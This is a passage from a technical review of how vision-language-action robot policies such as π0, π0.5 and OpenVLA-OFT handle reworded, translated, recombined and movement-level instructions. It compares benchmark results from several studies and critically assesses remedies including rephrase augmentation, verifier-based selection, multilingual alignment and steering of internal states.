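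This is weaker evidence than it looks. The replacement amounts to giving the action network the original instruction, so it would work even if the backbone's output for the paraphrase contained nothing about the task. A second experiment, by Yin and Zhang, avoids this problem. They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which paraphrasing tends to shift the backbone's output, then removed those directions from the output on two other tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 trials. The correction contains no information about which task to perform, so that information must already have been in the output.

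When an instruction is paraphrased, a policy sometimes predicts movements closer to those for a different task. Yin and Zhang compared the movements VLA-Adapter predicted for paraphrases with those it predicted for the ten original instructions. The closest match was the right task in 67.5% of cases, compared with 94.1% for π0.5.

One remedy is to encode the instruction separately from the image, using a frozen text model, T5, and to train a new action network on the result. Without any paraphrases in training, this raised VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5 gained only two percentage points and made little use of the T5 encoding, since its success rate was still 74.0% when T5 was given the wrong instruction.

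Yin and Zhang also built a policy that keeps text and image separate until the action network, and they describe its robustness to rewording as near-perfect. It succeeded in 92% of trials with the original sentences and 91% with ten paraphrases. But most of the paraphrases keep the familiar nouns ("switch the stove on"), and the policy's success rate on the full LIBERO-Para set was 72.5%.

### Ordinary speech and irrelevant remarks

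People word requests to robots differently from benchmark instructions. Watts and Cui showed 37 people videos of the 12 π0 tasks and asked them to request each one from a child, an adult and a robot. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with the 363 different requests they collected, compared with 36.1% with the standard instructions.

People also add irrelevant remarks to their instructions. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rephrase LIBERO instructions, and separately attached irrelevant text to the originals. This text was either random ("the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy mood") or a short statement of another object's location ("the bowl is in the basket"). The table shows π0's success rates (%) in simulation.

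| Suite | Original | Human paraphrase | Long random remark | Location of another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.7 | 88.0 | 76.9 | 80.9 |
| Object | 97.5 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Goal | 91.5 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 55.6 |
| Long | 88.5 | 79.3 | 64.4 | 73.0 |

π0's losses are largest on Goal, as expected if it needs the instruction there to choose a task. Its losses on the other suites aren't negligible, though, and other policies lost more. UniAct, a small VLA, fell from 86.5% to 44.6% on the Object suite with human paraphrases, even though that suite's scenes nearly identify the task.

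Irrelevant remarks of three to five words did more harm when they resembled a command or named objects in the scene than when they were random. In Habitat, a simulated home, a robot was told that there was an apple on the sofa and then told to find a lid. It went to the sofa, then wandered around picking up the wrong things. Using a language model to remove the irrelevant text first helped with random remarks but much less with these two kinds.

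There is little evidence from real robots. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a speech recogniser to transcribe instructions containing dialect, unusual word order and irrelevant talk, then gave the transcripts to a real arm. Errors in the transcripts led π0 to misplace objects, for example by putting a cup beside the table. The overall scores combine these trials with disturbances to the camera, lighting and motors, so they are weak evidence about the effect of language alone.

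### Training on more phrasings

The usual remedy is rephrase augmentation, which attaches several wordings to each demonstration, but it only partly solves the problem. Watts and Cui tested a π0 model that had already been trained this way. They estimate that the augmentation improved success on natural requests by 20% in relative terms, yet the 61-point swing over the word "purple" remained.

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, tested π0 in SimplerEnv with deliberately difficult phrasings. Augmentation raised its success rate on four familiar tasks only from 41.5% to 44%. They also call the improvement on three unfamiliar tasks modest, but their other figures imply a rise from 29.7% to about 49%. The unfamiliar tasks have several objects in the scene, so the policy has to use the instruction to identify the right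 one.

Augmentation can teach a policy that "range" and "stove" mean the same thing, but not that it needs the sentence at all.

Guo and colleagues select the examples more carefully. Their method trains π0 to produce the demonstrated movements under many disturbances, and at each step favours the type of disturbance that currently raises the training loss most. On LIBERO, success with replaced words rose from 78.7% to 91.3%, and with rearranged sentences from 84.7% to 93.9%. Success with ambiguous or distracting prompts rose by only one point. When the disturbances were chosen at random, success with replaced words stayed the same and the other two results got worse.

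Training for consistency could teach a policy to ignore its instructions, so a gain in consistency is more convincing if the policy also passes a counterfactual test.

### Rewriting the instruction first

Watts and Cui reword the instruction without changing the policy. They scored 5,453 combinations of task and phrase, using simulated trials where possible and otherwise measuring how well π0's predicted gripper movements matched recorded demonstrations. A language model then turned the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Another model follows these rules to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot moves.

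On 12 simulated tasks not used to create the rules, the best type of rulebook raised π0's success rate by 16–27% relative to a baseline of 23–26%, or about 4 to 6.5 percentage points. Part of the gain came from rewriting the requests at all, even without the rules. Compared with a model that rewrote the same requests without the rules, the improvement was 6–11% on human requests and 5–7% on requests written by a VLM, but 23–29% on adversarial ones.

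The same procedure raised π0.5's success on fine-tuned LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%, partly by changing "hot plate" back to "stove". It had no effect on other tasks.

Rules of this kind can only fix patterns that hold across tasks, and no fixed rule about "purple" would suit both eggplant tasks. Rewriting can also make a good instruction worse. Rewriting without the rules lowered π0's success on the standard sentences from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this result is uncertain because each task had only one sentence.

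### Choosing among phrasings with a verifier

CoVer, the method of Kwok and colleagues, tries several wordings and picks one at every step. Before the robot starts, a VLM looks at the scene and writes eight versions of the instruction. The policy then proposes five action chunks for each version, and a separate network, the verifier, scores all 40 by how well they fit the image and the user's original request. If *s_{k,j}* is the score of chunk *j* under wording *k*, CoVer chooses the wording with the highest average

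$$S_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_{k,j}$$

and executes the best chunk for that wording. Averaging keeps one lucky proposal from deciding which wording wins.

The verifier learns from demonstrations alone, so it needs no recordings of failures. During training, it has to pick out the movements that belong with each instruction and image from a large batch that also includes movements from other demonstrations.

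In the SimplerEnv tests, adding the verifier to π0 beat rephrase augmentation by 15 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. Combining the two gave the highest success rates, 65.5% on familiar tasks and 62.0% on unfamiliar ones. Picking one of the VLM's rewordings at random gave almost no benefit on average, so the benefit depends on which rewording is chosen. On two tasks with a real arm, CoVer raised the success rate by 30 points on one and 60 on the other. With π0.5 on PolaRiS, a harder simulated benchmark, it raised the success rate only from 3.8% to 13.1%.

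π0.5 takes 56 milliseconds to produce one proposal on a fast graphics card. Producing and checking 32 takes 873 milliseconds, so a full set of 40 would take most of a second or longer.

Watts and Cui couldn't reproduce the benefit. On their 12 tasks, CoVer lowered the augmented π0's success from 24.5% to 21.6% with adversarial wording, from 26.0% to 22.8% with natural wording and from 36.1% to 26.4% with standard instructions. They had confirmed that the CoVer software matched its published baseline with the verifier switched off, and a different definition of success didn't change the result. Using an augmented policy can't explain the discrepancy either, because Kwok and colleagues got their best results with one. The two studies used different tasks and phrasings, so the verifier may work well only on some of them.

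## Instructions in languages other than English

Translating an instruction is a harsher test than paraphrasing it, because nearly every word changes while the meaning stays the same. A policy that recognises tasks by familiar nouns has almost nothing to match. The test is still reasonable, because many backbones could process several languages before they were trained to control a robot. A policy that uses its backbone's language ability should work in any language the backbone handles well.

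In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) machine-translated the instructions in LIBERO and SimplerEnv into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. They also ran each policy with no instruction as a baseline. If a policy does no better with a translated instruction than with none, it probably got nothing useful from the translation. The table shows how many percentage points each policy's success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell compared with English. All tests ran in simulation.

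| Policy | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| π0.5 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.0 | 46.5 | 81.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with a GR00T-style action network | 17.5 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with a GR00T-style action network | 2.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |

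OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 perform about the same with a non-English instruction as with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls to chance, about 10%, in every case. π0.5 handles unfamiliar English far better than other languages. In tests by Yin and Zhang, it succeeded on 73.6% of reworded English instructions for the same ten tasks.

The last three policies have backbones from the Qwen-VL family, whose training data includes a lot of Chinese. Although its robot training included no Chinese instructions, the Qwen3-VL policy succeeded in 95.5% of trials in Chinese, compared with 10.5% in French.

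Chen and colleagues conclude that the languages in the backbone's training data cause the gap. That fits the Chinese results, but Qwen-VL was also trained on text in other languages, and the policies built on it mostly fail when instructed in those languages. The explanation also doesn't fully fit Cosmos Policy, which comes from a video-prediction model. Chen and colleagues class it as English-centred, yet it keeps about half its success rate in French, so its text encoder has probably learned some French.

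They also compared the average internal representation of each instruction across languages. In a Qwen3-VL policy, the Chinese and English versions lie close together and the others lie further away. In π0.5, every non-English version lies far from the English one. How closely a backbone has tied a language to English may therefore matter, and the ability to read the language may not be enough.

### Why averages over the suites mislead

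With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT lost 28.6 points on average across the four LIBERO suites. It lost 89 points on Goal but only one on Object, where the scene alone nearly determines the task, so the average is not good evidence that the policy understood most of the instructions.

In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the same two policies in nine foreign languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation, including the lowest and highest among the nine languages.

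| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, nine languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 | 97.8 | 67.8–75.4 |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 | 98.8 | 67.8–80.8 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 | 97.6 | 11.4–16.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 | 93.4 | 70.8–77.6 |
| Average | 97.1 | 50.8–65.3 | 96.9 | 55.4–61.2 |

Success on Goal falls almost to zero, although Dong and colleagues describe the drop as 30–50%. On Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT scored lower with foreign-language instructions than the 83.2% that Fang and colleagues measured with a blank instruction, so unfamiliar text apparently disrupts its movements, as it does those of π0.5.

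A wrong instruction in the same language is a better baseline than a blank one. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, trained a policy on English and Greek instructions and tested it on LIBERO-Long. It succeeded in 84.6% of trials with the correct Greek instruction and in 82.6% with the Greek instruction for a different task. On LIBERO-Goal, the same training recipe produced a policy that scored 13.6% in Greek, close to chance. Testing only on LIBERO-Long, without the wrong instructions, would have suggested that the robot understood Greek.

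SimplerEnv can mislead in the other direction. The Qwen2.5-VL policies that Chen and colleagues tested there almost never succeeded without an instruction, so any success in a foreign language looks like understanding. The version with a GR00T-style action network put the eggplant in the basket in 75% of Arabic trials and 66.7% of English ones. But it succeeded in only 8.3% of Arabic trials with the spoon and in none with the blocks. It probably doesn't understand Arabic and would succeed in the eggplant scene with almost any sentence. Giving it a wrong Arabic instruction would have tested that.

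The same problem affects another of their findings, that the type of action network plays an essential role. With a Qwen3-VL backbone, networks that refine movements from noise lost less performance on translated instructions, on average, than one that generates movements as FAST tokens, the format π0-FAST uses. On Goal in Chinese, the FAST version did lose far more, dropping 32 points against 2 to 10.5 for the other three designs. But in French, all four designs scored between 7% and 21% on Goal. Much of the average advantage therefore comes from tolerating strange input in scenes that reveal the task.

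### Adding a language through demonstrations

A multilingual backbone may contribute little by itself. Kirouane and colleagues trained a policy on English instructions alone, using NVIDIA's Cosmos3 robot models with Qwen3-VL as the language component. With Greek instructions, the policy scored about 9% on Goal in each of three training runs, no better than with wrong instructions.

They then attached a machine-written Greek instruction to each demonstration alongside the English one. Greek success on Goal rose to 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. English success varied by one point across the same runs. Success on individual tasks varied even more, with "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" succeeding in 0%, 94% and 0% of Greek trials. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how well a method teaches a new language.

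On a larger LIBERO suite of 90 tasks, the gain was small. The bilingual policies averaged 27.4% with correct Greek instructions and 20.5% with wrong ones, compared with 62.5% in English. If the wrong-instruction score is what a policy gets without using language, Greek retained only

$$\frac{27.4 - 20.5}{62.5 - 20.5} \approx 16\%$$

of the benefit of an English instruction. Policies trained only on Greek did worse still, with a margin over wrong instructions of at most 2.7 points.

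The bilingual policies had also partly overfit to one translator's phrasing. When a different language model wrote the Greek test instructions for Goal, success fell by an average of 23.3 points. Replacing nouns in the English instructions lowered success by only 4.7 points, even though it changed more of them. Training on seven Greek phrasings per task roughly halved the drop in Greek.

Most of the Greek failures were grounding failures. Kirouane and colleagues checked which task, if any, the robot had completed at the end of 100 Goal episodes in each language. In 82% of the Greek failures, it had completed a different task, which never happened in the English failures. The check covers one policy from one training run.

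### Mixed-language instructions

Bilingual speakers often mix languages within a sentence, which is called code-switching. Chen and colleagues imitated this by having a language model put one to three English nouns or verbs back into each translated instruction. On Goal, this raised π0.5's success rate from 5.5–16% to 60.5–77%, depending on the language, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 10% to 26–54%.

This is what we would expect if the policy were matching nouns. The English word "stove" alone narrows the ten Goal tasks to three, and a second familiar noun often identifies the task, so the policy may have used nothing else in the sentence. Chen and colleagues didn't test nouns and verbs separately, but an English "put" would probably have helped much less, since most of the ten tasks involve putting something somewhere.

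Including English words in the instructions didn't help everywhere. On SimplerEnv, three Qwen2.5-VL policies lost 13 to 18 points with mixed French and English, but only 9 to 12 with French alone. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and these policies already performed fairly well with French in those scenes.

### Aligning the languages during training

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Multilingual Principal Component Alignment (MPCA), trains the backbone to represent a sentence similarly in every language. They translated a set of 50,000 questions about images into the four languages and co-trained a Qwen3-VL policy on these questions and the LIBERO demonstrations. The training loss is

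$$L = L_{\text{VLM}} + L_{\text{VLA}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left(1 - \cos\left(U^{\top} h_{i,j},\; U^{\top} h_{i,\text{en}}\right)\right)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses for answering questions and predicting movements. In the third, *h_{i,j}* is the average representation of sentence *i* in language *j* at the backbone's middle layer, *U* contains the 128 directions in which these representations vary most, and λ is 0.01. The penalty is zero when the non-English and English versions point the same way along those directions, because their cosine is then 1. A backbone that represented every sentence identically would also avoid the penalty, but it could no longer answer the questions.

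The table shows success rates (%) on Goal. The middle row uses the same penalty without restricting it to the 128 directions.

| Training | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 97.5 | 95.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Penalty on the full representation | 93.5 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 87.5 |
| MPCA | 97.0 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 92.0 |

These gains are large, and performance in English barely drops. The principal components contribute little, since the simpler penalty does nearly as well in most languages. Co-training on the translated questions without a penalty also helped, though less.

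It isn't clear how well the method would work on new instructions. In the main text, Chen and colleagues describe translating only the image questions, but in the appendix they describe the training data as translations of the benchmark instructions. If the policy trained on the French sentences used in the test, it may have learned them only as ten more labels.

### The steps at which language matters

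Dong and colleagues looked for the moments in an episode when the instruction has the most influence. They used gradients, which measure how much the predicted movement changes when an input token changes slightly. At each step *t* of an English episode, they averaged the size of the gradients over the instruction tokens and over the image tokens, and took the ratio:

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}}}$$

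The ratio varied widely within an episode. Where it was high, the policy's internal state under a non-English instruction tended to differ most from its state under the English one.

They then corrected the policy while it ran, without retraining it. Beforehand, they stored internal states from English demonstrations and marked the half with the highest ratios as critical. During a foreign-language episode, the method finds the five stored states most similar to the current state *h_t*. If enough of them are critical, it moves the current state towards their weighted average:

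$$h_t^{\text{new}} = h_t + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_t - h_t)$$

Setting α to 0.8 for π0.5 moves the state most of the way to the English average. For OpenVLA-OFT, α is 1, so the English average replaces the original state. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the nine languages and four suites.

| Steps corrected | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| A random half | 62.5 | 65.4 |
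| Critical steps | 67.8 | 81.1 |
| All steps | 67.1 | 80.5 |

Correcting the critical steps works much better than correcting random ones, so the gradient ratio picks out steps that matter. But correcting every step works almost as well as correcting only the critical ones, so these results don't support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that language robustness is "fundamentally a step-wise control problem". An older method that adds one fixed shift at every step barely helped OpenVLA-OFT and made π0.5 slightly worse. Since correcting all steps with retrieved states works well, the fixed shift probably fails because it is too crude.

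The results on Goal are more informative than the averages because the Goal scene doesn't reveal which task to perform. OpenVLA-OFT stayed at 11–16% there after the correction, so its gains come from scenes that do reveal the task. π0.5 rose from 11.4–16.8% to 52.4–62.0%. The method couldn't have used the scene to choose which English states to retrieve, so π0.5's internal state must have contained some of the meaning of the foreign sentence. π0.5 therefore seems to encode more of the meaning of instructions in these languages than its behaviour suggests, much as VLA-Adapter's backbone preserved the task when Yin and Zhang paraphrased the instruction.

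Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions, which raised its average in Chinese from 51.7% to 86.8%. Training on only the critical half of the steps gave 85.5%, compared with 44.9% for a random half. However, the policy trained on the random half scored 0% on both Goal and Long, lower than before fine-tuning. The training seems to have damaged that policy, so it is a poor comparison.

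### Translating into English first

A simpler remedy would be to translate the instruction into English before the policy receives it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues measured success rates with this approach. However, Dong and colleagues translated their non-English instructions back into English to check the quality of the translations. The policies' predictions from these back-translations agreed with their predictions from the original English 98–99% of the time, so translating first would probably recover nearly all of the lost performance on these benchmarks.

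But this is an easy case, because the sentences began as benchmark English and the same translation service handled both directions. A real speaker's request would usually be translated into an English paraphrase, which may contain object names unfamiliar to the policy. In the Greek training data, the word for "stove" also means "kitchen", so a mistranslation could easily make the robot put the bowl in the wrong place. One language model could translate a request and adapt it to wording the policy knows, combining translation with the rewriting rules of Watts and Cui.

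Some robot systems already have a component suited to this step. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a planning model reads the user's request and writes simpler instructions for the VLA. *ReLI* (2025) converts commands in many languages into a set of basic robot actions, so no learned policy has to interpret the foreign text.

All the success rates above come from simulation, and the foreign-language instructions were machine-generated. There is little evidence from real robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) includes a test with instructions in a new language, such as Spanish, on a real two-armed robot. The model had some success where the baselines failed completely. The tests of its successor also include other languages, but the published score combines them with paraphrases and typos.

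Kirouane and colleagues translated 53,096 instructions from DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. They had no robot on which to test the resulting policy, so they could only compare its predicted movements with recorded ones. A correct English instruction reduced the prediction error by 2.28% relative to an unrelated instruction, and a correct Greek one reduced it by 0.03%. The policy had completed only 5% of its planned training, so its response to Greek instructions might have improved with more training.

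## New combinations of verb and object, and instructions about how to move

Recombination pairs a verb the policy has learned with other objects and an object it has learned with other verbs. Every word in the instruction is familiar, whereas translation makes nearly every word unfamiliar. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests recombination with a carrot and a banana on a table.

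| | Carrot | Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° | Demonstrated | Held out |
| Move back by 5 cm | Held out | Demonstrated |

A policy that has memorised whole sentences has no stored response to "rotate the banana" if that sentence was not in its training data. It might instead follow a similar sentence that it has memorised, either moving the banana back because the noun matches or rotating the carrot because the verb matches. To follow the new instruction reliably, it must have learned "rotate" and "banana" separately.

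Training on this grid does little to make the policy use the verb. The policy needs the noun to choose between the two objects on the table, but it can then fit the demonstrations perfectly without the verb.

A wholly new object would add an empty column to the grid, and a new skill would add an empty row. These tests are harder because the policy may not recognise the object or may never have learned the movement. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) notes that VIMA-Bench and other earlier benchmarks also held out combinations of familiar objects, attributes or skills.

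### New wording without new combinations

Some tests of new instructions, such as LIBERO-Para, don't hold out any combination of verb and object. Yin and Zhang developed Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR) because VLA-Adapter's backbone processes the instruction together with the current image, which makes its output less stable. Giving the backbone a fixed dummy image, while the real images still reached the action network by another path, raised success on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 61.6%. GSR instead gives the backbone the real image and the fixed sentence "perform the task", and encodes the actual instruction only with T5.

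Keeping the sentence separate from the scene might also help with new verb–object pairs, but the experiments don't test that. LIBERO-Para rewords ten trained tasks, and the real-robot pilot also used trained tasks. In that pilot, GSR succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the original wording and 12 of 30 with new wording, while the ordinary VLA-Adapter failed every trial. GSR succeeded only at picking up objects and failed every time it had to stack them.

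In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained five policies on 2,520 simulated demonstrations of 600 tasks and tested them at five levels of difficulty. Each level adds one change to those before it: small shifts in position, larger shifts, rearranged scenes, altered or unfamiliar objects, and finally reworded instructions. π0.5's success rate fell from 65.2% at the first level to 24.1% at the fourth and 18.0% at the fifth.

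Rewording the instructions at the fifth level lowered success rates by an average of 3.26 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues describe as modest, but each policy lost 25% to 34% of the successes it still had at the fourth level. The fifth level measures sensitivity to wording, not recombination, because the task stays the same. Likewise, Xu and colleagues vary the structure or wording of instructions and the layout in their "compositional" tests of APT.

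### The right object, the wrong movement

Tsagkas and colleagues ran their test on a real SO-101 arm in four scenarios, each with two objects and two skills. They recorded 16 demonstrations of each trained object-skill pair, then ran six trials per pair, making 48 trials on trained pairs and 48 on swapped ones. A trial earned one point for the right object, one for the right behaviour and one for completing the task. The table gives the percentage of possible points earned.

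| Policy | Trained pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| OTTER, with a frozen vision-language model | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| w²VLA, the researchers' own policy | 95.1 | 91.7 |

These scores include partial credit, so they aren't success rates. An arm that always chose the right object but made the wrong movement would score 33.3%, close to the results for π0.5 and OTTER. Both policies usually made this mistake. For example, when told to rotate the banana, they moved it back.

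One scenario swaps destinations rather than verbs, after training the policy to put corn on a plate and eggplant in a bowl. But π0.5 also scored only 41.7% when the choice was between rotating and moving back, and 44.5% when it was between poking and nudging. The training sets were very small, and the researchers kept π0.5's backbone frozen to prevent overfitting, so the results don't show what the policy would do after training on many verbs per object.

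Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with destinations in *Same Scene, Different Task*. They used cubes and plates in four colours and demonstrated only the four same-colour pairs, 50 times each, leaving 12 of the 16 combinations out of training. After standard fine-tuning, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 98.8–100% of simulated trials on the demonstrated pairs and 1.1–8.4% on the others. The researchers tested each combination from 50 starting positions with three random seeds.

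On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with demonstrated pairs and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one trial it correctly picked up the blue cube, then put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

Training the policies on separate steps and giving them the two steps as separate commands raised simulated success on new pairs only to between 12.7% and 25.7%, so long sentences are not the only difficulty. In the demonstrations, an arm holding a blue cube always went to the blue plate. Once the cube was in the gripper, a policy could therefore use a scene shortcut and predict the destination from the image alone.

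Yang and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, pairs training images with instructions for combinations missing from the demonstrations. No demonstration shows the right movement for such a pair, but others show the skill it requires next. CRAFT takes the policy's internal representation of that skill from the new pair and combines it with the image representation from a real demonstration of the skill. It then trains the skill representation so that the two together produce the demonstrated movement. This raised success on new combinations to 64.3–84.2% in simulation and to 43 of 60 trials on a real robot. Adding a third step, pressing a coloured button, reduced simulated success on new combinations to 31.9–62.6%.

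### Separating language from movement

A policy that fails on a new verb-object pair may have misread the instruction, or it may never have learned to make that movement with that object. Success on the trained pairs doesn't show which explanation is right, because a policy that can rotate a carrot may not be able to rotate a banana.

w²VLA learned from the same demonstrations and instructions as π0.5, but it processes the verb and the object separately. During training, it often has to predict movements without detailed image features, which keeps the object's appearance from determining the movement. Its high score shows that the demonstrations contained enough information to learn the swapped tasks, but not that π0.5 had learned the movements and failed to select them.

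Another control checks whether the arm grasps anything. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA to grasp one of five simulated objects. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing. The table gives results (%) from 100 episodes per condition.

| Object's region | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended near the named object |
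|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training for that object | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| New for that object | 0 | 31 | 2 |

The arm could still grasp objects in the new arrangement, though less often, but it no longer went to the right one. This is the instruction shortcut again, in a test where the required movement stays the same. But when the objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA grasped an object, right or wrong, in only 12% of episodes. Emukpere and colleagues describe the grasping skill as largely retained, but a policy that usually closes its gripper on empty space has lost some of that skill as well as the meaning of the noun.

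A more direct control brings the gripper to the right place and then lets the policy continue. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, write the probability of completing a step as

$$P(S) = P(B)\,P(S \mid B)$$

where *B* means reaching the area around the correct object or destination, and *S* means completing the step. If a policy gets there 40% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time, its overall success rate is 36%, although most of its movement skill is intact.

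π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of trials on 16 LIBERO tasks altered to have new targets, objects or scenes (50 trials per task), against 94.0% on the original tasks. The same study introduced ReGuide, a method that uses known object positions to move the gripper into a pose like those in the demonstrations, then returns control to the unchanged policy. Across the policies tested, ReGuide raised success on altered tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and up to 75 on a real arm.

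These gains suggest that the policies had kept much of their movement skill. But ReGuide also limits the policy's movements after returning control and sometimes releases the object itself, so some of the success may be due to ReGuide. ReGuide also can't correct a misunderstood verb. In the carrot-and-banana test, π0.5 was already at the right object when it made the wrong movement.

### Instructions about how to move

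The instruction "put the carrot on the plate" gives a goal, while "grasp the carrot by its green end" describes how to reach it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five policies could follow instructions about how to move in SimplerEnv. π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T are general policies, while InstructVLA and LangForce were designed to follow instructions better.

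The researchers collected failed trials and had a VLM use the video and simulator data to write a correction for each. They then restarted each trial from the same position with the correction, the opposite correction, or no correction but a new random seed. The table shows the percentage of failures that became successes.

| What changed | General policies, 390 failures | Instruction-following policies, 294 failures |
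|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 28.2 | 11.2 |
| Correction added | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Opposite correction added | 11.8 | 3.4 |

The first row isn't a fair baseline for the other two, because the corrected trials reused the random seed with which the policy had already failed. Comparing the correction with its opposite is fairer, and none of the five policies showed a statistically significant difference between the two.

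Park and colleagues also had a VLM advise each policy during the task. Corrections after detected failures made little difference on average, but continual step-by-step instructions lowered success by 12.9 points for the general policies and 17.0 for the other two.

They suspect that the training data is responsible. In BridgeData V2, a single sentence describes a whole demonstration, in which the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. The sentence identifies the task, but the policy has to get the next movement from the images, so it has little opportunity to learn how a change in wording should affect a movement within the same task.

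### Training with an instruction for each segment

To test this explanation, Park and colleagues divided 43,771 Bridge episodes into segments and used a language model to turn existing movement annotations into 272,662 instructions, about six per episode. They fine-tuned all five policies with each segment's instruction added to the task instruction. Control policies received the same amount of training on the same demonstrations, but with only the original task instructions.

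This is the clearest control for separating the effect of language from the effect of movement, because both groups learned from the same movements. If only the policies with segment instructions respond to directions, the difference must come from the added language.

The researchers compared each arm's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. The paths differed in the right direction in about 84% of episodes after segment training, compared with 53% for the controls, where chance is 50%. If the words determined the direction in some episodes and it was random in the rest, the words would have determined it in about 68% of episodes after segment training and 6% for the controls.

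But task success hardly changed. Without extra advice, the policies with segment training averaged 52.8% and the controls 50.9%. The main practical gain was that continual advice now lowered success by 2.0 points instead of 13.1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether the policies benefited from instructions that changed during the episode or from the added descriptions of movement.

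*YUBI-STAG* (2026) reports a larger practical benefit on a longer task. A robot trained with a description of each action could complete the word "BED" from letter blocks, which it never did when trained with one instruction for the whole task. Each method was tested only ten times per word.

A policy that responds to directions may still interpret them according to the scene. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a policy that, when told to move left, usually moves left and down towards an object if its gripper is empty, and left and up towards a container if it is holding something. This helps when the instruction leaves out obvious details, but could be a problem when someone wants an unusual path.

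Park and colleagues tested more demanding instructions with SIMPLER-IN, a simulated benchmark. Its three tasks require the robot to take a particular path around an invisible barrier, grasp a carrot at one end, or place an object on one half of a towel. The policies with segment training followed the grasping instruction in 35.3% of successful trials and the placement instruction in 44.4%, no better than chance. They never followed the path instruction. The segment instructions mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned the kinds of details these tasks require.

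The path result doesn't show that the policies misunderstood the words. The barrier was on each side in half the trials, so an arm that always approached from one side would have avoided it half the time. The score of zero suggests that the usual path crossed the barrier in both positions, and the policies may never have learned a suitable detour. The near-chance scores on the other two tasks are also ambiguous, because an arm that can only grasp one end of the carrot would score about 50%.

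A better test would first establish that the policy can make both movements, then ask for each from the same starting position. *FineVLA* (2026) uses such pairs of instructions on a real robot, such as rotating a pen clockwise or counter-clockwise. It also tests a new combination by training the robot to fill the right bowl with its right hand and the left bowl with its left, then asking it to put a block in the right bowl with its left hand.

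## Choosing the right object among several

A robot usually has several objects within reach, so the instruction has to single one out with a phrase called a referring expression. The phrase can use a name ("the ketchup"), an attribute ("the upside-down cup"), a relation ("the can closest to the toy plane") or a place in an order ("the third object from the left"). An instruction about number, such as "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl", doesn't single out an object, and the robot has to work out whether to add one or take one away. Any object that isn't requested is a distractor.

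A policy can learn a name as a label for one object, but "third from the left" refers to a different object in each scene, so the policy has to compare the objects in front of it.

When a robot fails on a crowded table, the policy may have chosen the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. It may have chosen the right object, but the arm hit a neighbouring one or missed the grasp. Or the arm may have reached for a familiar target from training, regardless of what else was on the table.

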